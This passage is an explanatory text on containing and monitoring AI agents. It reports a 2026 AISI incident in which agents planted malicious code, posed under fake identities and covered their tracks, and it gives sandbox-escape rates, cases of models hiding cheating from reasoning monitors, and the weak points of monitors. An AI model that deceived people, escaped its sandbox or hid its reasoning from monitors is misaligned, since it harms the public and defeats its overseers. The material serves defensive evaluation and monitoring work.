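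Evaluators have strong reasons to want realistic tests of hacking skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute replaced public "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden string, because they were too simple and gave a poor picture of how defenders monitor a network. The replacements are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software.

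AISI also gave agents in its cyber ranges open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. An evaluator who withholds this access might underestimate how much a model could help a criminal, but granting it means that the agent's actions online affect real websites and people.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs. The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately allowed the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

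On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all the transcripts and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across 10 runs. The table combines AISI's figures with the count of Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

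| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of its runs. The other five models never did, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged only about nine runs each, and nine runs without an incident are compatible with a rate of up to 28%.

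The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages. Wiping a virtual machine between runs does not remove what an agent has posted online.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code as a proposed change, and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

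People stopped the attack. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious examined it in an isolated environment. SC Media reports that a 24-year-old warned the maintainer, and that the agent then used another fake account to try to discredit the warning. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

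AISI identified several causes. In some runs, it had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. The misconfiguration cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed for the intended solution. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. It also had no monitor built to watch the evaluation live, and general security monitoring raised the alert about three days after the behaviour began.

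The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked those systems. AISI's mistake was to let the agents reach the whole internet. In the toolkit's terms, the evaluation had strong host isolation but almost no network isolation. The programmer Simon Willison found the lack of network sandboxing the most surprising part of the incident.

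AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The same settings had become more dangerous because the models had improved. Choosing a different model would not have reliably prevented the problems. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation, the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

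### The institute's reforms

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

On 1 October 2026, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute announced that it had completed a first phase of changes and could resume most of its testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work, which covered three commitments from August:

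- AISI tightened its controls on internet access. Its plan was to add fine-grained network controls to the cyber ranges, as its other evaluations already had, and to require a justification for internet access instead of allowing it by default.
- It introduced real-time monitoring, designed to flag or block actions outside the task while an evaluation is running.
- It reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. Designers should assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and should check that it can solve the task by the intended route.

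Fine-grained network controls might let an agent download a program from a software library but not open an account or post a message. This preserves much of the realism that AISI wanted. The controls still need care, because an approved website may accept uploads as well as downloads.

In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) said the changes were based on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. On this view, a model's record of good behaviour does not justify a weak boundary.

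### Wrong settings and broken boundaries

Evaluators can choose the right boundary and still set it up incorrectly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from 30 July 2026, describes three hacking tests in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

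The false instruction probably made the error more dangerous, because a model that relied on it would treat any system it reached as part of the exercise. One simple precaution is to try to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox before each test and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

Finding such incidents afterwards takes much more work. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the set containing the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

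In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic halted live internet access for its internal evaluations after Claude had exploited security flaws and submitted an unauthorised form. This went further than correcting individual settings. Tests of web browsing can continue with stored copies of websites, but this favours containment over realism because stored copies do not change, respond or fail as live sites do.

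### Tempting an agent with a weakened sandbox

To find out whether an agent would leave its sandbox, evaluators have to give it a chance to leave. AISI sometimes tests whether agents can escape, while Anthropic uses its Siren test to measure whether they will leave when leaving is easy. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish.

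In a test of the refund agent, the identity service could be down while an exposed file outside the sandbox holds an administrator's password that would let the agent mark Ann as verified. A tester can run this test safely with two boundaries, a weak inner one that the agent can cross and a strong outer one that protects real systems.

Recent Claude models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of Siren's cases, although they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often three models used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox. The rates for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are far below a fifth:

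| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The two sets of figures probably differ because they count different events. An agent that finds the password file has reached outside the sandbox, but it has not yet used the password.

The drop from 39% to about 3% is large, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to favour either model. In a test of 500 scenarios, it would be a single case. The newer models still sometimes cross the boundary, but these rates don't predict how often any of the models would do so in ordinary work, because the scenarios are unusually tempting and the model may suspect it is being tested.

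O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried three simple ways to reduce the behaviour: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model (which AISI had not done in full), automatically checking actions before they run, and giving the model tools to report and view weaknesses in the sandbox. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would lower a rate of 33% to about 1.3%. That is a large reduction for a few added instructions and checks, but the sandbox boundary would still have to stop the remaining cases.

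### Official guidance on test environments

The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) on 12 November. It is intended mainly for organisations that test AI systems' hacking skills, especially where agents can run code, hold credentials or use networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It advises them not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends four main actions:

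- Work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Grant few permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke.
- Rehearse the emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test.
- Fix weaknesses, and apply the lessons of incidents to later tests.

Most of this guidance would also suit the shop. If a test agent obtains a key to the live payment system, having the key expire after ten minutes limits the loss. A rehearsal would show whether the person on duty can stop a thousand simulated conversations at once. The guidance does not cover production environments, so the shop needs separate controls for the agent that serves real customers.

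### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let $R$ be everything that the sandbox permits the agent to affect. If the isolation software has no exploitable flaw and its settings match the tester's intentions, then for every sequence of actions $a$ that the agent could attempt,

$$\textit{affected}(a) \subseteq R$$

This claim covers all runs and does not depend on the model's weights, because it concerns only the software around the model. It holds even for an agent that tries to do as much damage as possible.

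The guarantee does not limit harm within $R$. In AISI's evaluation, $R$ included the open internet, so the agents could attack strangers while staying inside it. The guarantee also does not cover behaviour after release, when the shop replaces the toy database with the real one and connects the agent to a bank. If the agent issues a hundred early refunds in the sandbox and no real money is lost, the sandbox has worked as intended, but the agent is still unfit for use. Evidence about the agent comes from the traces that testers record in the sandbox, and it has the same limits as any other evidence from test runs.

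Researchers can formally verify some isolation software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof, checked in Isabelle, that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 system stops programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission. In 2021 Shih-Wei Li and colleagues proved that a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, protects each virtual machine's data from the others.

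These proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and they do not cover every indirect leak, such as information that one program can infer from another's timing. They also do not check whether the configuration is safe. Verified virtual machines would not have prevented AISI's incident, because the machines did what AISI had set them up to do.

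## Monitoring: detecting bad behaviour in a running agent

Once the shop connects its refund agent to a real bank, the agent is no longer sandboxed and its mistakes can affect customers' money. The shop can still use a monitor to watch the agent and flag or block some of its actions.

Some monitors enforce a fixed rule, such as the refund rule, which a short program can check. Others use learned classification, in which a model gives each action or session a score or a verdict. This is useful for behaviour that nobody can define exactly. For example, a thief who has Ann's password can pass the identity check and so satisfy the refund rule, but a model reading the chat might still flag that "Ann" gets her own address wrong and wants the money on a new card. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that developers now commonly use an LLM as the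 monitor.

Learned monitors differ in what they read:

| What it reads | What it might notice in the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions (tool calls and replies) | A refund to a card that the customer added a minute ago | The reason for an action that looks normal |
| Written reasoning | "The customer is upset, so I will skip the check" | Anything the model does not write down |
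| Internal activations | A pattern that usually accompanies deception | Patterns that nobody has learned to recognise |

Monitors also differ in when they act and what they do. A monitor can log an event, alert a person, pause the agent or block an action. It can block a refund only if it runs before `process_refund`. If it reads sessions after they finish, it can alert the staff, who then have to try to get the money back. A shop that buys its model from another company usually cannot read the model's activations and may see only a summary of its reasoning.

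### Detection, false alarms, coverage and delay

Four measures describe how well a monitor works. Two of them are rates:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{bad actions flagged}}{\text{all bad actions checked}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless actions flagged}}{\text{all harmless actions checked}}$$

Most learned monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more bad actions but also flags more harmless ones, and a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate therefore means much without the other.

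*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting misuse by people who talk to Anthropic's Claude models, rather than misbehaviour by an agent. After each reply, the software adds a short instruction to assess the conversation, and the model outputs the type of harm (if any), a priority score for human review, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

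Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that the monitor checks. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its staff use. According to Blockchain News, it covered over 99.9% of the traffic, and the remainder came from bespoke or local set-ups. That remainder may matter more than its size suggests, because bad actions could be concentrated there. If half of all bad actions happened in unmonitored traffic, a monitor that detected 95% of the bad actions it checked would catch only 47.5% of the total.

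Delay is the time between an action and the monitor's response. OpenAI's monitor reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, adds that it used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read tool use and reasoning, then sent suspicious cases to people. In AISI's July incident, the first alert came about three days after the behaviour began. Half an hour is much faster, but still too slow to stop a refund, which takes a second. Checking each action before it runs avoids this problem but slows the agent. If a check takes two seconds, checking 20 tool calls adds 40 seconds to the customer's wait, so the shop might run that check only before payments.

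### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the shop's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 95% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 alerts, 95 (0.94%) are real. More than 99% of the alerts are false even though the false-alarm rate is 1%, because that rate is the share of harmless actions that trigger an alert, and harmless actions outnumber bad ones by about 10,000 to one.

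In general, if a share $b$ of actions is bad (the base rate), $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The monitor is still useful, because a flagged action has about a one in 106 chance of being bad, compared with one in 10,000 for an action picked at random.

Reviewing 10,094 alerts at five minutes each takes about 840 hours, or nearly five months of one person's full-time work. The reviewer dismisses about 105 false alerts for each real one, and may come to dismiss real ones out of habit. If the shop instead lets the monitor block actions without review, the monitor blocks 9,999 harmless actions, including refunds to customers who are entitled to them.

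Better detection would hardly change this. A monitor that caught all 100 bad actions would still produce 9,999 false alerts, so under 1% of its alerts would be real. With detection unchanged, reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real alerts to 8.7%. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless action in 10,500.

A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. A coding agent may take 100 actions in one session. If each action had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the errors were independent, about 63% of harmless sessions would contain at least one alert.

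### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to pass each alert to a slower, more careful monitor before a person sees it. Suppose this second monitor, perhaps a larger model with access to the whole session, confirms 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. About 86 real alerts and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half of the alerts that reach a person are now real, and reviewing them takes about 16 hours instead of 840.

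The reviewer examines only about 1% of actions, so each check can be expensive. If each check costs 100 times as much as one by the first monitor, adding the reviewer roughly doubles the total cost. Running the reviewer on every action would multiply the cost by 100.

A chain like this catches fewer bad actions than its first monitor does alone, here about 86 instead of 95, and it can't catch any action that the first monitor let through. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer does well on the cases the first monitor got wrong, but if both are models with similar training, they may make similar mistakes. If the reviewer confirmed 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and only 4% of the alerts reaching people would be real. The shop therefore has to measure the reviewer's accuracy on the first monitor's alerts, since it could be much higher on ordinary traffic.

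By October 2026, OpenAI had built its internal monitoring in layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: probes that read the model's activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. The first layer uses the least compute and runs on every token the model generates. People respond after the automated layers.

The priority score from Zhang and colleagues' method also lets reviewers who have time for 500 alerts start with the most serious ones instead of taking them in order of arrival.

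### LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall, free software that Meta released in 2025, lets developers add learned monitors to their agents. One monitor, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that screens incoming text for injected instructions. Another, AlignmentCheck, has an LLM read the agent's trace and judge whether the agent is still working on the user's request. Meta tested them on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. Using both monitors reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75%, but also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7%.

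The reduction was measured on AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, which the leading models soon came to resist without a firewall. Most of the time, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks also got past several classifiers that screen incoming text. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much protection LlamaFirewall would add to a current agent.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may learn why the agent is taking an action, sometimes before the agent takes it. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI research from March 2025 on coding agents that cheated on their tasks. Monitors that read the reasoning detected the cheating far more accurately than monitors that saw only the actions.

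The research also found that this advantage is easy to lose. When OpenAI penalised a model during training for writing about cheating in its reasoning, the model could learn to keep cheating without stating its intention. This can happen because the model can reduce the penalty either by no longer cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its written reasoning.

Google later produced the same effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging progress by the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise a model's written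 reasoning.

A developer can follow that policy and still lose sight of a model's reasoning, because more capable models need to write less of it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In AISI's tests of unreleased models, Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that monitoring depends on and found many weakening, some faster than expected.

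Tracking this decline requires a way to measure it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three types of test for written reasoning:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
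- Process tests check whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can tell if the result has some property, for example that a program passes its tests by cheating.

In an intervention test of the refund agent, a tester could add a line to the chat in which the customer claims to be a supervisor. If the claim makes the agent skip the identity check but does not appear in the agent's reasoning, a monitor that reads only the reasoning would not detect the cause.

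In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) consider chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect but promising enough to invest in, and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. For the shop, that means reading the agent's reasoning when it is available, but never treating an innocent-looking explanation as proof that a refund was proper.

### Monitoring internal activations

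As models write down less of their reasoning, monitors that read their activations become more important. The simplest are linear probes, like those that distinguished test from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive replies. A probe adds very little computation, so a developer can run it on every token. However, each probe scores only one pattern, which someone must have thought of in advance.

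A newer method translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to read:

1. They take a list of activations $h$ from the original model.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, turns $h$ into a written description $t$.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only $t$ and produces a new list of activations $\hat{h}$.
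4. Training rewards both copies for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$.

The description has to contain the information because the reconstructor works from nothing else. Nobody needs to label examples or decide beforehand what to look for. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although its output never mentioned one, so a monitor of written reasoning would have missed them.

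The weakness lies in step 4, because training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. The two copies could settle on wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main findings with independent methods. That is good support for those findings, but a monitor has to interpret thousands of new cases without such checks. Writing a description also takes far more computation than running a probe.

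In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them in additional monitors is still sensible, because a monitor that catches a few cases the others miss is valuable even if it misses many itself, provided that its false alarms do not overwhelm the reviewers.

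### What a detection rate guarantees

In the million-action example, the table listed five bad actions that the monitor missed. A real shop would not know that number. It could count its alerts and check which were real, but the missed cases would be mixed in with almost 990,000 harmless actions.

Developers can estimate a monitor's detection rate by testing it on cases known to be bad. OpenAI tests its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming. If a monitor flags 95 of 100 known bad cases, its true detection rate on cases of that kind is probably between about 89% and 98%. The estimate applies to real use only to the extent that real misbehaviour resembles the test cases, and recorded incidents include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed.

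Comparing a monitor's flags with human reports has the same bias. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's March monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, and others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report behaviour that is easy to see, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

Auditing a random sample of ordinary traffic, which OpenAI also does, avoids this bias but requires very large samples. Suppose the shop's staff examine 10,000 unflagged actions and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the rate of bad actions among all unflagged actions is below about 0.03%, which still allows for nearly 300 missed cases. With 95 caught, the detection rate could be as low as 24%.

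Monitoring can therefore guarantee at most an estimated detection rate for known kinds of bad behaviour in the traffic it covers. It gives no estimate for kinds that are missing from the test set. Agents and attackers can also evade monitors, so a rate measured on undisguised misbehaviour may be too high for misbehaviour that is deliberately hidden.

Outsiders have so far had little chance to check developers' figures. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect a serious attempt by an agent to escape oversight, and can themselves be trusted. The last claim needs testing because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the faults of the agents being monitored.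 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that the public should be able to follow, one of which is the oversight of agents' actions.

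## Formal rules around an unverified model

Developers can prove that a monitor enforces a fixed rule, even though nobody can prove the model safe. The proof assumes that the model may output anything, including the most harmful tool call, and shows that the code around it still enforces the rule. With a learned monitor, developers can at best estimate the detection rate.

### A guard with two states

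For the refund rule, that code can be very short. A guard in the scaffold sits between the model's request for a tool call and the tool. It has two states and starts every conversation in the locked one.

| State | Event | What the guard does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | The identity service reports a match | Passes the result to the model | Unlocked |
| Locked | The identity service reports no match | Passes the result to the model | Locked |
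| Locked | The model requests `process_refund` | Blocks the call and returns an error message | Locked |
| Unlocked | The model requests `process_refund` | Runs the call | Unlocked |
| Either | Anything else | Lets it through | Same as before |

Suppose a refund has gone through. The guard runs `process_refund` only when it is unlocked, it starts locked, and only a match from the identity service unlocks it. The service must therefore have reported a match earlier in the conversation. This argument holds for conversations of any length and for any model, even one an attacker controls completely, because it doesn't depend on how the model chooses its requests.

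It does make claims about the scaffold:

- Every route to the money passes through the guard. If the agent can run code and finds the payment system's password in a file, it can pay someone without calling `process_refund`.
- The guard takes the result directly from the identity service. If it searched the conversation for the words "identity confirmed", a customer could simply type them.
- When the guard itself fails, it blocks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, chose the opposite for the guards they built, so that a bug in a guard would not stop legitimate calls. If one of their guards crashes, the call goes ahead, and the proof no longer applies.

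### What a guard can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a guard of this kind, which monitors a program's steps and can halt it but has no access to what it would have done next, can enforce only safety properties. The decision to halt is based only on the steps so far, so it is right only if no continuation could have been acceptable, which is the condition that defines a violated safety property.

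No guard of this kind can enforce "every entitled customer eventually gets a refund", because blocking a call never brings a refund closer.

Adding a deadline to a promised refund makes the promise a safety property, which a monitor can check. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small automaton that starts a countdown when an obligation arises, cancels it when the agent responds, and enters a violation state if time runs out. But stopping an agent that has missed the deadline does not pay the customer, so to guarantee payment, the scaffold would have to issue the refund itself.

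Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, has the same limit. Its rule language can express requirements about the future, such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it". If the model tries to finish while the file is still open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error. Its main theorem therefore covers sessions that end normally.

### Rules checked before each action

Developers rarely want to write an automaton by hand for each rule. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language in which a rule names an event, a condition and a response. The refund rule would look like this:

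```
rule @verify_before_refund
trigger
    process_refund
check
    !identity_verified
enforce
    stop
end
```

Before the agent calls `process_refund`, AgentSpec evaluates `identity_verified`, an ordinary function that the developer supplies, and stops the agent if the result is false. AgentSpec could instead ask a person, run a fixed action, or have the model re-examine its decision. Re-examination leaves the next step to the model, so a proof that depends on the refund being blocked requires a stricter response.

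Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions. In their table, a coding agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333. The rate is 91% (333 of 364) after excluding two of the 25 risk categories, in which inspection showed that the programs did not contain the flaw in question. People let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the result shows that AgentSpec's language can express such rules, but it is weaker evidence about risks that nobody has described.

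With AgentSpec's rules in place, the agent completed no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories of simulated household tasks, but its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A shop using such rules should expect a similar drop whenever a rule's condition also covers safe actions.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C checks the model's output while the model is still producing it. For an open model, where the software can see the probability of each possible next token, it works roughly as follows:

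1. The model writes the name of a tool, such as `process_refund`, and then its arguments, within a grammar that allows only well-formed calls.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
4. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true, looks for some continuation of the trace that satisfies every rule.
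5. If it finds one, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C rewinds the model to the point before the tool's name and samples again.

If repeated attempts fail, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that records an error. It also discards any call that the solver does not approve within a time limit. Companies that host models on their own servers do not expose all the token probabilities, so with these models Agent-C has to discard the whole reply and request another instead of rewinding. The guarantee stays the same, but the agent performs worse. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks within policy with rewinding and 36.5% with new requests.

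Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary tasks from $\tau$-bench and 34 in which the user tries to get the agent to break the policy. Across all 199, GPT-5 followed the policy 83.7% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with Agent-C. The 100% is roughly what the theorem predicts, so it mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The effect on useful work is more surprising. It is measured by "utility", which counts a task only if the agent completes it correctly and within the policy.

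| Model | Ordinary tasks | Safe success alone | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The gains are small for the stronger models and large for the weaker one, which broke the policy in almost two thirds of tasks when unrestrained. Agent-C was not always the best choice. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B scored higher with AgentSpec's rules, at 38.7%. Agent-C also raised this model's average time on ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

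### Forecasting a violation

A rule enforced only at the last moment may come too late to prevent a violation. *ProbGuard* gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A guard that intervenes only at the tenth minute has no time to get the robot back.

The monitor in *ProbGuard* estimates the danger in advance. It reduces each moment of a run to a few yes/no facts, counts how often past runs moved from one combination of facts to another, and stores the results as a Markov chain, a table of transition probabilities. A model checker then calculates the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold chosen by the operator, the monitor intervenes. Suppose the shop has had 60 sessions in which the identity service was down and an unverified customer was waiting, and the agent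 went on to request a refund in 9 of them. The estimated probability of staying safe is then about 85%, so a monitor with a 90% threshold would step in before the request.

In the household tests, the usual intervention was to add a warning to the model's prompt. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent kept 80.4% of its original task completion. The model can ignore such a warning. A stricter setting that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but lowered task completion further.

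The method formally guarantees that, with enough sampled runs, its estimate is probably close to the true value. The driving experiments used only 30 runs per scenario, which the researchers acknowledge is far too few for the guarantee to apply. The warnings were still useful, arriving as much as 15.84 seconds before a violation with a threshold that caused no false alarms. However, the driving system was not an LLM agent, and an estimate learned from past runs becomes outdated when the shop changes its model or its customers change their habits. Forecasting adds little for the refund rule, because the violation is a single call that a two-state guard can block.

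### Checks before deployment

Some developers restrict the model to a workflow instead of letting it choose freely among all its tools. The workflow is a graph whose nodes are steps, such as "classify the request", "ask a person" and "issue the refund", and whose edges are the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks such graphs before the agent runs. Its software extracts the graph from four popular frameworks, so developers don't need to build a separate model of the workflow.

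To check the refund rule, the software would combine the graph with an automaton like the guard's and explore every pair of a graph node and an automaton state. If it can reach the refund node while the automaton is still locked, the rule fails, and the software outputs the path. For example, a workflow would fail if its branch for damaged goods led straight to the refund. The software treats every branch as possible, so its proof does not depend on the model's choices. The checks finish in under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

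In a collection of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects, such as a step with no way out, and 55% violated a policy requiring human approval. Xavier and colleagues built these workflows themselves to try out the software, and they say the figures do not show how common such faults are in real products. The method also provides little information about the basic loop of an LLM agent, in which one node can call every tool in any order. For one of the frameworks, the software infers what a node does partly from its name, so a step called "human review" might pass the check even if no person reviews anything.

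VeriGuard, which Lesly Miculicich and colleagues published in 2025, works in two stages. Before deployment, an LLM writes a policy as program code, and the system tests that code and tries to prove that it meets a formal specification, revising it until the proof succeeds. During use, the system checks each action against the finished policy. The computationally heavy reasoning happens only once, and the proof removes the need to trust the model that wrote the policy. Someone still has to make sure that the specification captures what the agent's operator wants.

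Proofs can also cover the extensions that people add to agents. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts for a job such as emailing receipts, and it comes with a list of the capabilities it needs. Metere aims to prove that a skill cannot use any capability outside this list. One analysis computes an overestimate of everything the scripts could do. A typed interface rejects any of the model's tool calls that need an undeclared capability. A model checker then goes through all short sequences of calls, about 214 million for ten capabilities and eight calls.

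With such a proof, a shop could install a receipt-emailing skill knowing that it cannot issue refunds, provided the runtime intercepts every call. The proof is less useful for a skill that issues refunds. That skill's list of permitted calls has to include `process_refund`, and the list does not control whom the skill pays or when.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, defends against prompt injection by giving trusted instructions and untrusted text to different models. One model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values, such as an order number. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

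Suppose a thief hides a note in an order record telling the agent to send the money to another card. The note cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the note. It might still corrupt a value the program uses, but the policy can block payment to any card whose number came from the order's notes.

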